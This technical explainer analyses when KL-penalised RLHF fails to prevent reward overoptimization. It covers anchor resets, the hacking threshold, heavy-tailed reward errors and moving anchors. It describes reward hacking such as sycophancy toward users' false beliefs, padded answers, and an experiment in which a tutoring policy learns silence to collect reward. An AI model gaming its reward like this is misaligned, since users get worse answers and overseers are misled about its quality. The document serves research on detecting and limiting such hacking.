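ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 NVIDIA training procedure, is the best-known use of resets with reasoning models. It periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer's state, the running averages that set the size and direction of each update. The resets are meant to keep the penalty from dominating the loss, which would otherwise stall training after a few hundred steps, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

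In *Scaling Up RL*, largely the same team (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already write out its reasoning, using GRPO with β = 0.0001. The training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight consecutive runs.

| Run | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Training on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, until validation scores fell |
| 2 | A reset, with the same settings as before |
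| 3 | Added instruction-following data |
| 4–5 | Added a penalty for responses that failed to end properly |
| 6–7 | Two resets, and 32 sampled responses per prompt instead of 16 |
| 8 | Doubled the maximum length to about 16,000 tokens and returned to 16 responses |

The final model improved on the starting model by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains are the combined effect of the whole recipe. Part of the improvement on puzzles came from better formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag and so failed even simple arithmetic.

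The transition from Run 1 to Run 2 gives the clearest evidence about resets, because the other settings stayed the same. When the researchers continued Run 1 without a reset, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, validation scores kept improving. But the reset changed both the reference and the optimizer state, and no reported run changed only one of them. The researchers also tended to reset when scores had just fallen or stalled, so some recovery might have followed anyway.

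The small value of β makes the result harder to explain by a change of target. With a fixed reference, the target is the ordinary tilted policy. On a question with a right-or-wrong reward, that policy at β = 0.0001 multiplies the base model's odds of being right by e^10,000. It was therefore already right almost every time on any question the base model could answer, and changing the reference could hardly improve it. If the new reference did help, it must have done so by changing the path training took.

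It is also unclear how a penalty this small could dominate training. In the update that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* gives for ProRL, the penalty adds β·(π_ref/π − 1) to the weight on each token. At β = 0.0001, this matches an advantage of 1 only when the reference model gives the token about 10,000 times the probability that the policy does. A few tokens with ratios that extreme might have dominated training, and the team did observe sudden spikes in divergence. But clearing the optimizer's state is an equally plausible explanation for the recovery.

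*Scaling Up RL* does not test APMD as the theory describes it. APMD uses a penalty weight comparable to the size of the reward, resets many times, and solves each round accurately. The NVIDIA team used a very weak penalty and only a few resets.

### A controlled comparison

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared resets with a fixed anchor more directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The table shows how often that model scored each policy's summaries higher than the reference summaries.

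| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed anchor | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| DPO, fixed anchor | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

Resets helped GRPO considerably in three of four cases and made little difference to DPO. The researchers also varied β for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with a fixed anchor, and no value they tried matched the result with resets. If optimization were exact, several rounds at one β would be equivalent to a single run at a smaller β, so the failure to find a match is good evidence that resets changed the path of training as well as its target.

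Ackermann and colleagues did not measure coverage, so their results do not show that resets prevented coverage collapse. They propose a different mechanism, in which long training between resets leads to flatter optima where the reward model is more accurate. They also note that resets require many more gradient steps, so part of the advantage may come from longer training.

The advantage of resets disappeared in the second experiment, which used general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. With the best settings found for each method, models trained with resets won 17.4% of comparisons at 0.5 billion parameters, 27.1% at 1.5 billion and 49.2% at 3 billion. Models trained with a fixed anchor won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%, respectively.

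### Training without a penalty

Besides DAPO, Huang and colleagues list Open-Reasoner-Zero as a successful reasoning recipe without a KL penalty, and Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3. Their success may seem surprising, since the lower bound is most severe without a penalty.

Right-or-wrong rewards explain much of the discrepancy. With such rewards, the average reward on a single prompt equals the probability of giving a best response, so the two rise and fall together. The collapse in the theorem requires a response nearly as good as the best one, which partial credit can create. For example, *Scaling Up RL* rewarded programs by the fraction of tests they passed, so a program that passed most tests could in principle crowd out one that passed them all.

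Experiments on dropping the penalty have had mixed results. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with rule-based rewards for correctness and format. The 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with one, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.9% without and 72.4% with. The NVIDIA team found that entropy fell quickly under GRPO without a penalty, and that even β = 0.0001 slowed the decline. They argue that dropping the penalty suits base models that have not yet learned to write out their reasoning, but that models already good at this have more to gain from staying close to their starting point.

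Coverage can still deteriorate with right-or-wrong rewards when many prompts share the same weights, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy on the hardest prompts falls. Ackermann and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without a penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group of test questions and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. The decline is far too small to resemble an exponential collapse, and overfitting could also explain it because these were test questions.

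## At what point does more optimization lower true reward?

More optimization lowers true reward once the covariance between proxy and true reward under the current policy turns negative. The covariance under the base model may still be positive then, so a reward model that looks reliable before training can become harmful during it. In the running example, true reward peaks at β ≈ 0.69, while proxy reward keeps rising as β falls further. Developers can't locate the peak from proxy reward or KL divergence, so they need to measure true reward.

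### The covariance formula

Under the tilted policy, average true reward is

E[V] = Σ π_base(y)·V(y)·exp(λ·U(y)) / Z(λ).

Differentiating with respect to λ brings down a factor of U in the numerator, and the derivative of log Z is E[U]. The quotient rule then gives

dE[V]/dλ = E[U·V] − E[U]·E[V] = Cov(U, V),

where every average runs over the tilted policy at that λ. Setting V = U recovers the variance formula behind the reward–KL frontier. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to describe when a proxy improves while true value stalls or falls.

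Suppose the reward model in the running example scores A and B correctly but C far too high, and the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and −2.

| λ | β | Proxy reward | True reward | Cov(U, V) | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 1.44 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.42 | −0.50 | 0.87 |
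| 3 | 0.33 | 2.05 | −0.69 | −1.47 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.81 | −1.72 | −0.51 | 6.04 |

Each response contributes π(y)·(U(y) − E[U])·V(y) to the covariance. Under the base model, B contributes +0.209 and C only −0.005, because C is rare. By λ = 1.44, C has grown to 3.7% of responses, and its contribution of −0.167 cancels B's +0.167. Beyond that point, C's growth lowers true reward more than B's growth raises it.

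Dividing by the rate at which divergence grows, λ·Var(U), gives the change in true reward per extra nat:

dE[V]/dKL = β·Cov(U, V)/Var(U).

The ratio on the right is the slope of a regression of true reward on proxy reward among the policy's current responses. For a perfect proxy, the slope is 1. In the example, the slope is about 0.5 at λ = 1, so the last nat adds about half as much true reward as proxy reward.

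A developer who measured the covariance only under the base model would start at 0.30, add 0.20 per unit of λ, and predict a true reward of 0.70 at λ = 2, but the actual value is 0.42. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that for any measurable behavior, including a model's tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, the base-model covariance with the reward gives the direction of change only for small tilts. For larger tilts, the exact total change is the behavior's base-model covariance with exp(λ·reward), divided by Z. They warn that a few rare responses with very high rewards can dominate this covariance and reverse its sign.

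More optimization can also lower true reward while the policy is still better than the base model. In the example, this happens between λ = 1.44 and λ ≈ 2.2. Comparing the trained model only with the base model would not reveal the decline.

### The hacking threshold

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the peak the hacking threshold and argue that there is at most one. They mainly study methods that sample several responses from a fixed model and use the proxy to choose among them, such as best-of-N, but their theorem also covers tilted policies. It makes these assumptions:

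- A single number θ, such as λ or N, controls the strength of optimization.
- Raising θ shifts probability toward higher proxy scores, in the sense that the ratio of new to old probability increases with the score.
- At each θ, the rate of change of a response's log-probability also increases with its score.
- True reward is bounded. (Adding a constant then makes it non-negative.)

By the theorem, average true reward under these conditions changes direction at most once as optimization increases. It can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues call the last case "reward grokking".

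For a tilted policy, the rate of change in the third assumption is U(y) − E[U]. It is negative for low-scoring responses and positive for high-scoring ones, and multiplying it by a non-negative true reward adds no sign changes. The proof applies the classical variation-diminishing theorem: if a fixed function changes sign once, its average under such a family of distributions changes sign at most once as θ grows. That average is the derivative of true reward, so true reward would have at most one turning point.

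This conclusion can fail because the function changes with λ. E[U] rises with λ, so the score at which the function changes sign moves too. Suppose the running example also includes a response D with a proxy reward of 5, a true reward of 2, and a base probability of one in a million, taken from A. True reward rises to 0.55 near λ = 1.44, as before, and falls to −0.20 near λ = 3. Then D displaces C, and true reward climbs to 0.99 at λ = 4 and 1.83 at λ = 5. The curve turns twice even though all four assumptions hold.

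*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a sounder version for best-of-N. The curve of true reward against N has no more turning points than the curve of average true reward against proxy rank.

A short argument gives the same result for tilted policies. For any level c, E[V] − c has the same sign as

Σ π_base(y)·(V(y) − c)·exp(λ·U(y)).

By a version of Descartes' rule of signs, this sum crosses zero at most as often as V − c changes sign when the responses are listed in order of proxy reward. If true reward rises and then falls along that list, V − c changes sign at most twice, so average true reward crosses each level at most twice. It therefore can't have two turning points, because it would then cross some level three times. In the original example, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −2, average true reward has a single peak. With true rewards of 0, 1, −2 and 2, it could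 turn a second time.

This condition applies to one prompt at a time. Gui and colleagues point out that if true reward peaks early on easy prompts and late on hard ones, the average over prompts can have several peaks even though each prompt has only one.

### Finding the threshold

HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, needs a calibration set of responses with both proxy and true scores. It replaces the proxy scores with their ranks, estimates the derivative of true reward with respect to θ, and searches for the θ where that derivative is zero. When the selection rule is a tilt, this condition is Cov(U, V) = 0. If the true-reward curve has two turning points, the search could return the trough instead of the peak, so computing the whole curve is safer.

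Another proposed method, best-of-Poisson, draws the number of samples at random instead of fixing it. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the base model is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's at the same average reward. Developers could therefore explore many tilts without training a model for each. However, these tilts use the ranks of the scores, while RLHF uses the raw scores, so a threshold found on ranks does not give the right β for training.

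Their first experiment used 60,000 responses that a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated for one prompt. They set true reward equal to the proxy except among the top-scoring responses, where it fell as the proxy rose. They then compared ordinary best-of-N with soft best-of-N, which picks among the samples at random but favors high scores. Even when only the top 5% of responses were affected, soft best-of-N at its best temperature gave about 10% more true reward from roughly 50 samples onward. This tests the search procedure but not the single-peak claim, because they designed true reward to rise and then fall once as the proxy increased.

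The second experiment is more realistic. It used small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs labeled by a larger reward model, and 12,600 scored responses to each of 800 prompts. In runs where true reward peaked and then declined, an ordinary hyperparameter search was enough to find a good stopping point. The best choice was not to optimize at all in runs where the proxy always conflicted with true reward.

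In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) extend the idea to several models. They use a small calibration set with true rewards to choose a weight for each model, and they allow negative weights for a proxy that is worse than useless.

A calibration set can miss the responses on which proxy and true reward disagree. In the running example, a set of 100 base-model responses usually contains no C. Without C, proxy and true reward agree on every labeled response, and the estimated covariance stays positive at every λ. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of proxy scores has little effect on best-of-N until N approaches 1/δ. A pool of M responses therefore cannot show that true reward keeps rising once N exceeds M.

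Sampling from the current policy helps because training has made C more common. At λ = 1.44, a set of 100 responses includes at least one C about 98% of the time.

### The overoptimization scaling laws of 2022

Before these theorems, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward rises and then falls with optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the gold score.

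With d = √KL, two formulas fit the gold score, measured relative to the starting policy:

- Best-of-N: d·(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is not the penalty weight.) Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the constants, since raising a/b by 0.5 multiplies the KL divergence there by e, or about 2.7. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the base model.

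The square root arises because, near the base model, reward grows in proportion to λ and divergence in proportion to λ². If U and V are jointly Gaussian under the base model, these proportions hold for every tilt, because tilting shifts a Gaussian's mean but leaves its covariance unchanged. In that case, true reward never peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about a proxy that equals true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, and they attribute most of the observed decline to the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data.

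The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted results with up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more training data both raised gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

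Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach similar scores, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. For example, best-of-13 in the running example picks B 98% of the time and C 1.3% of the time, for a proxy reward of 1.02 and a true reward of 0.95. The tilted policy with the same proxy reward has a lower KL divergence but a true reward of about 0.43. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of responses, so the size of C's inflated score does not affect how often it picks C.

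Gao and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to zero in most experiments. When they varied it, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably change the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training earlier. This fits the theory reasonably well, because a penalty should move training closer to the reward–KL frontier, which concerns only proxy reward. They caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

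The gold model is also a limitation. It shares an architecture and training approach with the proxies, so their errors may overlap. The design also leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want.

### Later measurements

True reward also rises and then falls without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fit about as well, so the data are stronger evidence for a peak than for the formula's logarithmic term.

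Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how gold reward depends on the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-N or a tilted policy could reach. This peak grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted just as well, so it is more certain that the peak grows slowly than that it follows the square root.

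Their theoretical model treats true rewards as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. If the KL budget is K nats and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The useful budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data-limited bound by only 37%.

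The theory explains a plateau in true reward better than a decline. Aouad and colleagues prove the matching lower bound with a proxy that equals the expected true reward given the data. Optimizing such a proxy never lowers expected true reward, however large the budget. Expected true reward can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong about the responses it ranks highest.

Such proxies may be uncommon on tasks with checkable answers. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 responses per prompt. Only one showed a statistically clear rise and fall. When Eurus-RM-7B was used to select Python programs, correctness peaked at two samples and fell 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three other reward models, the correctness of selected programs fell from the second sample onward, by 7.6 to 17.1 points in total. Declines might still appear with more samples,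 and these experiments did not train policies, which can move much further from the base model.

The evidence on the penalty is mixed. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested several penalty weights and found that gold reward rose consistently only near the initial policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) disagrees with Gao and colleagues and holds that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, although training may take more steps to reach that divergence. With exact optimization, the penalty weight would not affect gold reward at a given divergence, because a fixed anchor and proxy have only one tilted policy at each divergence below the maximum. Any difference must come from training runs that miss the frontier in different ways. The experiments by Ackermann and colleagues,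 in which no fixed penalty weight matched the results of anchor resets, also suggest that the path taken during training affects the result.

### What β can choose

For a given proxy and base model, β selects a point on a fixed curve. In the running example, the best β gives a true reward of 0.55, although a policy that always gives B would get 1. No β produces that policy, because any tilt strong enough to remove A also makes C common. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same objection to KL control in general, arguing that it shrinks the set of allowed policies but still optimizes a misspecified reward within that set.

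If the reward stays the same, resetting the anchor keeps the policy on the same curve. With β = 1 and each round solved exactly, the first three resets in the example give true rewards of 0.50, 0.42 and −0.69. Choosing where to stop therefore means choosing the number of rounds as well as β.

It is impossible to choose the right penalty from the proxy alone. If C's true reward were 3 instead of −2, the proxy would be perfect and the weakest penalty would be best, but proxy reward, its variance and the KL divergence would be the same at every step. A growing gradient may be a warning sign. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with another language model as judge, true reward collapsed as the gradient grew. Their theory links large gradients to sharp peaks in the proxy, but it does not cover a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

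Developers can get a more dependable answer by periodically sampling responses from the current policy, obtaining trusted labels for them, and estimating the covariance between those labels and the proxy scores. A clearly negative estimate means a slightly stronger penalty would improve true reward. One β for all prompts will still be too weak for some and too strong for others, because each prompt has its own curve.

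## When does the KL penalty fail to prevent reward hacking?

The KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from its anchor, whether the move is useful or harmful. It can fail to prevent reward hacking when the reward model's errors are sometimes enormous, when the base model already produces the exploit fairly often, when the anchor is only a prediction of the behavior developers trust, or when the anchor itself moves. With a fixed anchor, the penalty gives guarantees, but they are often too weak to be useful at common values of β.

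### What the penalty guarantees

Suppose the highest and lowest values of the proxy reward U differ by R. The tilted policy multiplies each response's base probability by exp(U/β)/Z. Z is an average of exp(U/β), so it is at least the smallest value of exp(U/β). The multiplier is therefore at most exp(R/β). The same limit applies to the probability of any event, such as a response containing a threat, because that probability is a sum over responses.

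In the running example R is 3, so at β = 1 no event can become more than about 20 times as likely as under the base model. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is e^20, or about 485 million. An event that occurs in one base-model response in a billion could then occur in about a third of the target's responses. With R still at 1, lowering the limit to 1,000 would require a β of about 0.145.

A second guarantee applies to every policy, including one that misses the target. It requires the reward U to be sub-Gaussian under the base model, meaning roughly that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, the average of exp(s·(U − mean)) must be at most exp(s²σ²/2) for every s.

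No policy's objective can exceed β·log Z, so for any β

E[U] ≤ β·KL + β·log Z.

The sub-Gaussian condition makes β·log Z at most the base model's average reward plus σ²/(2β). The gain over the base model is therefore at most β·KL + σ²/(2β). This holds for every β, so we can choose the one that gives the tightest bound, σ/√(2·KL):

gain in proxy reward ≤ √(2σ²·KL).

With σ = 1, a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a gain of at most 0.14, and 10 nats allow at most 4.5. Any reward with range R satisfies the condition with σ = R/2.

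If the true reward V is also sub-Gaussian under the base model, applying the same bound to −V shows that V can fall by at most √(2σ²·KL), however wrong the proxy is. This is useful at small divergences, but at 250 nats, which the over-optimized Reddit summarizer reached, it rules out only falls of more than about 22σ.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The second guarantee fails if the proxy has a heavy upper tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

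Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. It leaves the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The favored responses score at least t, so they add roughly c or more to the average reward. The divergence is approximately

(c/t)·log(c/(t·P(U > t))).

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t, so this KL penalty shrinks to zero as t rises. Suppose P(U > t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, so the base model's average reward is 1.5, and let c = 10.

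| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10^15 | 0.01% | 15.0 | 0.002 |

If P(U > t) were e^(−t) instead, the KL divergence would approach 10 nats as t grew, because extreme rewards would be too rare to favor with only a small divergence.

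A heavy upper tail also makes Z infinite at every β, so no penalty weight defines a target.

The result carries over to language models because a response's reward depends only on the finished text, and a policy can represent any distribution over finished texts. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If X is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, the policies in the construction have very high proxy rewards while their true reward approaches the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it does harm. If V is also heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence barely restricts the true reward, which could rise or fall.

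The problem can also arise without a KL penalty. Suppose a developer instead discards every response that scores below a threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error in the score is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true reward back to the base model's level.

Light tails and independence together give the opposite result. As β falls to zero, true reward grows without limit, provided that it has no upper bound. The reason is that exp(λU) splits into exp(λV)·exp(λX), so tilting by the proxy tilts V exactly as if there were no error. V and X stay independent at every tilt, and the covariance that determines the direction of true reward is just the variance of V, which is positive. (The proof assumes that a target exists at every β, which requires tails lighter than any exponential.)

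Independence is a demanding assumption, and it isn't enough for the proxy to be right on average at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true reward V follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so true reward stops growing. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because responses with V near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score.

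"Catastrophic Goodhart" tests whether two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, give heavy-tailed scores. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for text from a base model.

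A sample of 16,000 gives little information about events much rarer than 1 in 16,000, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. They report that average reward would rise by 0.02571, but from their own inputs the gain should be 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019. The printed figure would be right if the average were −0.33, so they may have dropped a minus sign. Either gain is tiny for such a large divergence. A stronger search might still find worse sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

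The theorem assumes a heavy-tailed reward. Strictly speaking, a language model with a limited context can't have one, because it can produce only finitely many responses and its reward therefore has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that a reward is heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches large enough values. The table supports their answer, since capping the reward at 10,000 would barely change the gain in the second row, which would still be 14.9.

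Capping the reward restores the exact target, but that target is worse than the policies in the table. The base model reaches the cap once in 10^12 responses, so a policy can always reach it with a KL divergence of log(10^12), or 27.6 nats. At β = 1, the resulting penalty of 27.6 is far smaller than the reward of 10,000, so almost all of the target's responses reach the cap. Preventing this would take a β above roughly 360, at which ordinary differences in reward would have almost no effect. A much lower cap would help, but it can cause other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore very large gains and losses if its rewards were clipped.

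Rare, extreme exploits are also hard to notice in a policy's output, because the policy matches the base model nearly all the time. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier blog version of this work, objected that training would have to sample these responses to learn from them, and that such extreme rewards would be easy to spot. The reply changed the post's original claim that detection would be "impossible" to "difficult", but kept the concern for future training methods whose internal workings people cannot inspect. For current methods the objection seems right, and logging the highest rewards in each batch would be an easy safeguard.

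### Exploits the base model already favors

The overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured probably did not come from heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's error depended on true reward, so that the responses the proxy overrated most were also bad. An exploit of this kind can work without an extreme proxy score, as long as it is common enough under the base model.

Let p be the base model's total probability of giving a response that uses the exploit. A policy that always uses it, and keeps the base model's relative probabilities among those responses, multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/p, so its KL divergence from the base model is log(1/p). This is 2.3 nats for an exploit that appears in 10% of base responses, 4.6 nats for 1%, and 13.8 nats for one in a million. Using the 1% exploit half the time gives a divergence of only 1.6 nats.

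Suppose the reference model uses an exploit in 1% of its responses to a prompt. Always using the exploit would then give a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, which at β = 0.05 is a penalty of 0.23 units of reward. If the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of every response with the exploit, and responses with and without it otherwise score alike, the target policy uses the exploit 99.6% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a bonus of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted preference for the response with the exploit among only 62% of raters.

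Many forms of reward hacking fit this description. Base models sometimes write long answers, agree with a user's false beliefs or copy sentences from a source, so tuning can make these habits universal with only a small KL divergence. Tuning a model to give only answers from an unusually careful set with a base probability of 1% would also require a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, so the penalty is no smaller for those answers than for the exploit.

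The KL divergence also need not grow with the length of the response. Once a response has begun in a certain style, the base model tends to continue in that style, so most of the divergence comes from the initial switch. Over 500 tokens, 4.6 nats averages less than 0.01 nats per token, which could easily look like no change.

### Anchors that imitate trusted behavior

A developer might accept some reward hacking but rely on the KL penalty to prevent acts that a trusted person would never commit. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this reliance is unsafe when the anchor is a model trained to predict what trusted people do.

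Training a reference model π_ref to predict trusted behavior makes KL(trusted‖π_ref) small. This training penalizes the model for giving low probability to things trusted people do, but hardly at all for giving some probability to things they never do. Tuning then limits KL(π‖π_ref). Together, these constraints still don't limit KL(π‖trusted), because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

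In the running example, suppose trusted writers never give C, and give A and B in the same proportions as the base model. The base model's only mistake is then the 0.1% probability it gives C, and KL(trusted‖π_ref) is only 0.001 nats. A policy that always gives C has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base model but an infinite KL divergence from the trusted writers, so penalizing divergence from the writers would have excluded C completely.

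Cohen and colleagues argue that better prediction would not remove such mistakes. Their theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the data and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. Suppose an event E has never happened before. For each hypothesis about how trusted people behave, another makes the same predictions until E occurs and then predicts a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.

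If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, its prior weight is smaller by a factor of 2^Δ. The data cannot widen this gap, because the two hypotheses have agreed about everything so far. A share of at least about 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's belief therefore goes to the switch, and a tuned policy can make the switch at a cost of at most Δ·log 2 nats. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.)

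Δ depends on how briefly a program can describe the reward, the event and one further number needed to search for a good policy. It does not depend on how cautious the trusted people were or how long the agent acts after the switch. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

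How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the size of Δ. If Δ were 200 bits, the switch could require up to 139 nats of KL divergence, far more than a limit of 10 nats for a whole episode would permit. But an agent allowed a few nats on every task could accumulate enough divergence to make the switch many times over. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend considering total divergence rather than divergence per token.

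The researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as both the anchor and part of the environment. The tuned policy wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, the untuned model wrote the student's side, and the reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token but couldn't find a good value. Either the policy found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the policy never learned. They then built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for each 256-token episode.

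At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence was a safe way to collect rewards. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns, after which the base model continued the pattern almost unaided. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. At 10 nats, it could establish the silence only part of the time.

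GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%. With the same total KL budget, empty turns were as frequent in longer episodes as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower.

A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for a policy to always show any behavior that the base model shows in at least one episode in about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would stay silent throughout one real conversation in 22,000, and conclude that the policy is further from human behavior than from the base model. But they did not measure how often real teachers stay silent, and web transcripts may contain blank turns for reasons unrelated to teaching. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can adopt simple exploits with little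 KL divergence from the base model. It is weaker evidence that imitation explains why this exploit needed so little, since an exploit common in the training data would have produced the same result. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also does not test the claim that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple.

### Anchors that move

The guarantees above are all relative to a fixed anchor. If each round's policy becomes the next anchor, the tilt accumulates, and after t rounds an event can be at most exp(tR/β) times as likely as it was under the original anchor. With R = 1 and β = 1, this limit is 2.7 after one round and 485 million after twenty, the same as for a single run at β = 0.05. It keeps growing without bound as more rounds are added.

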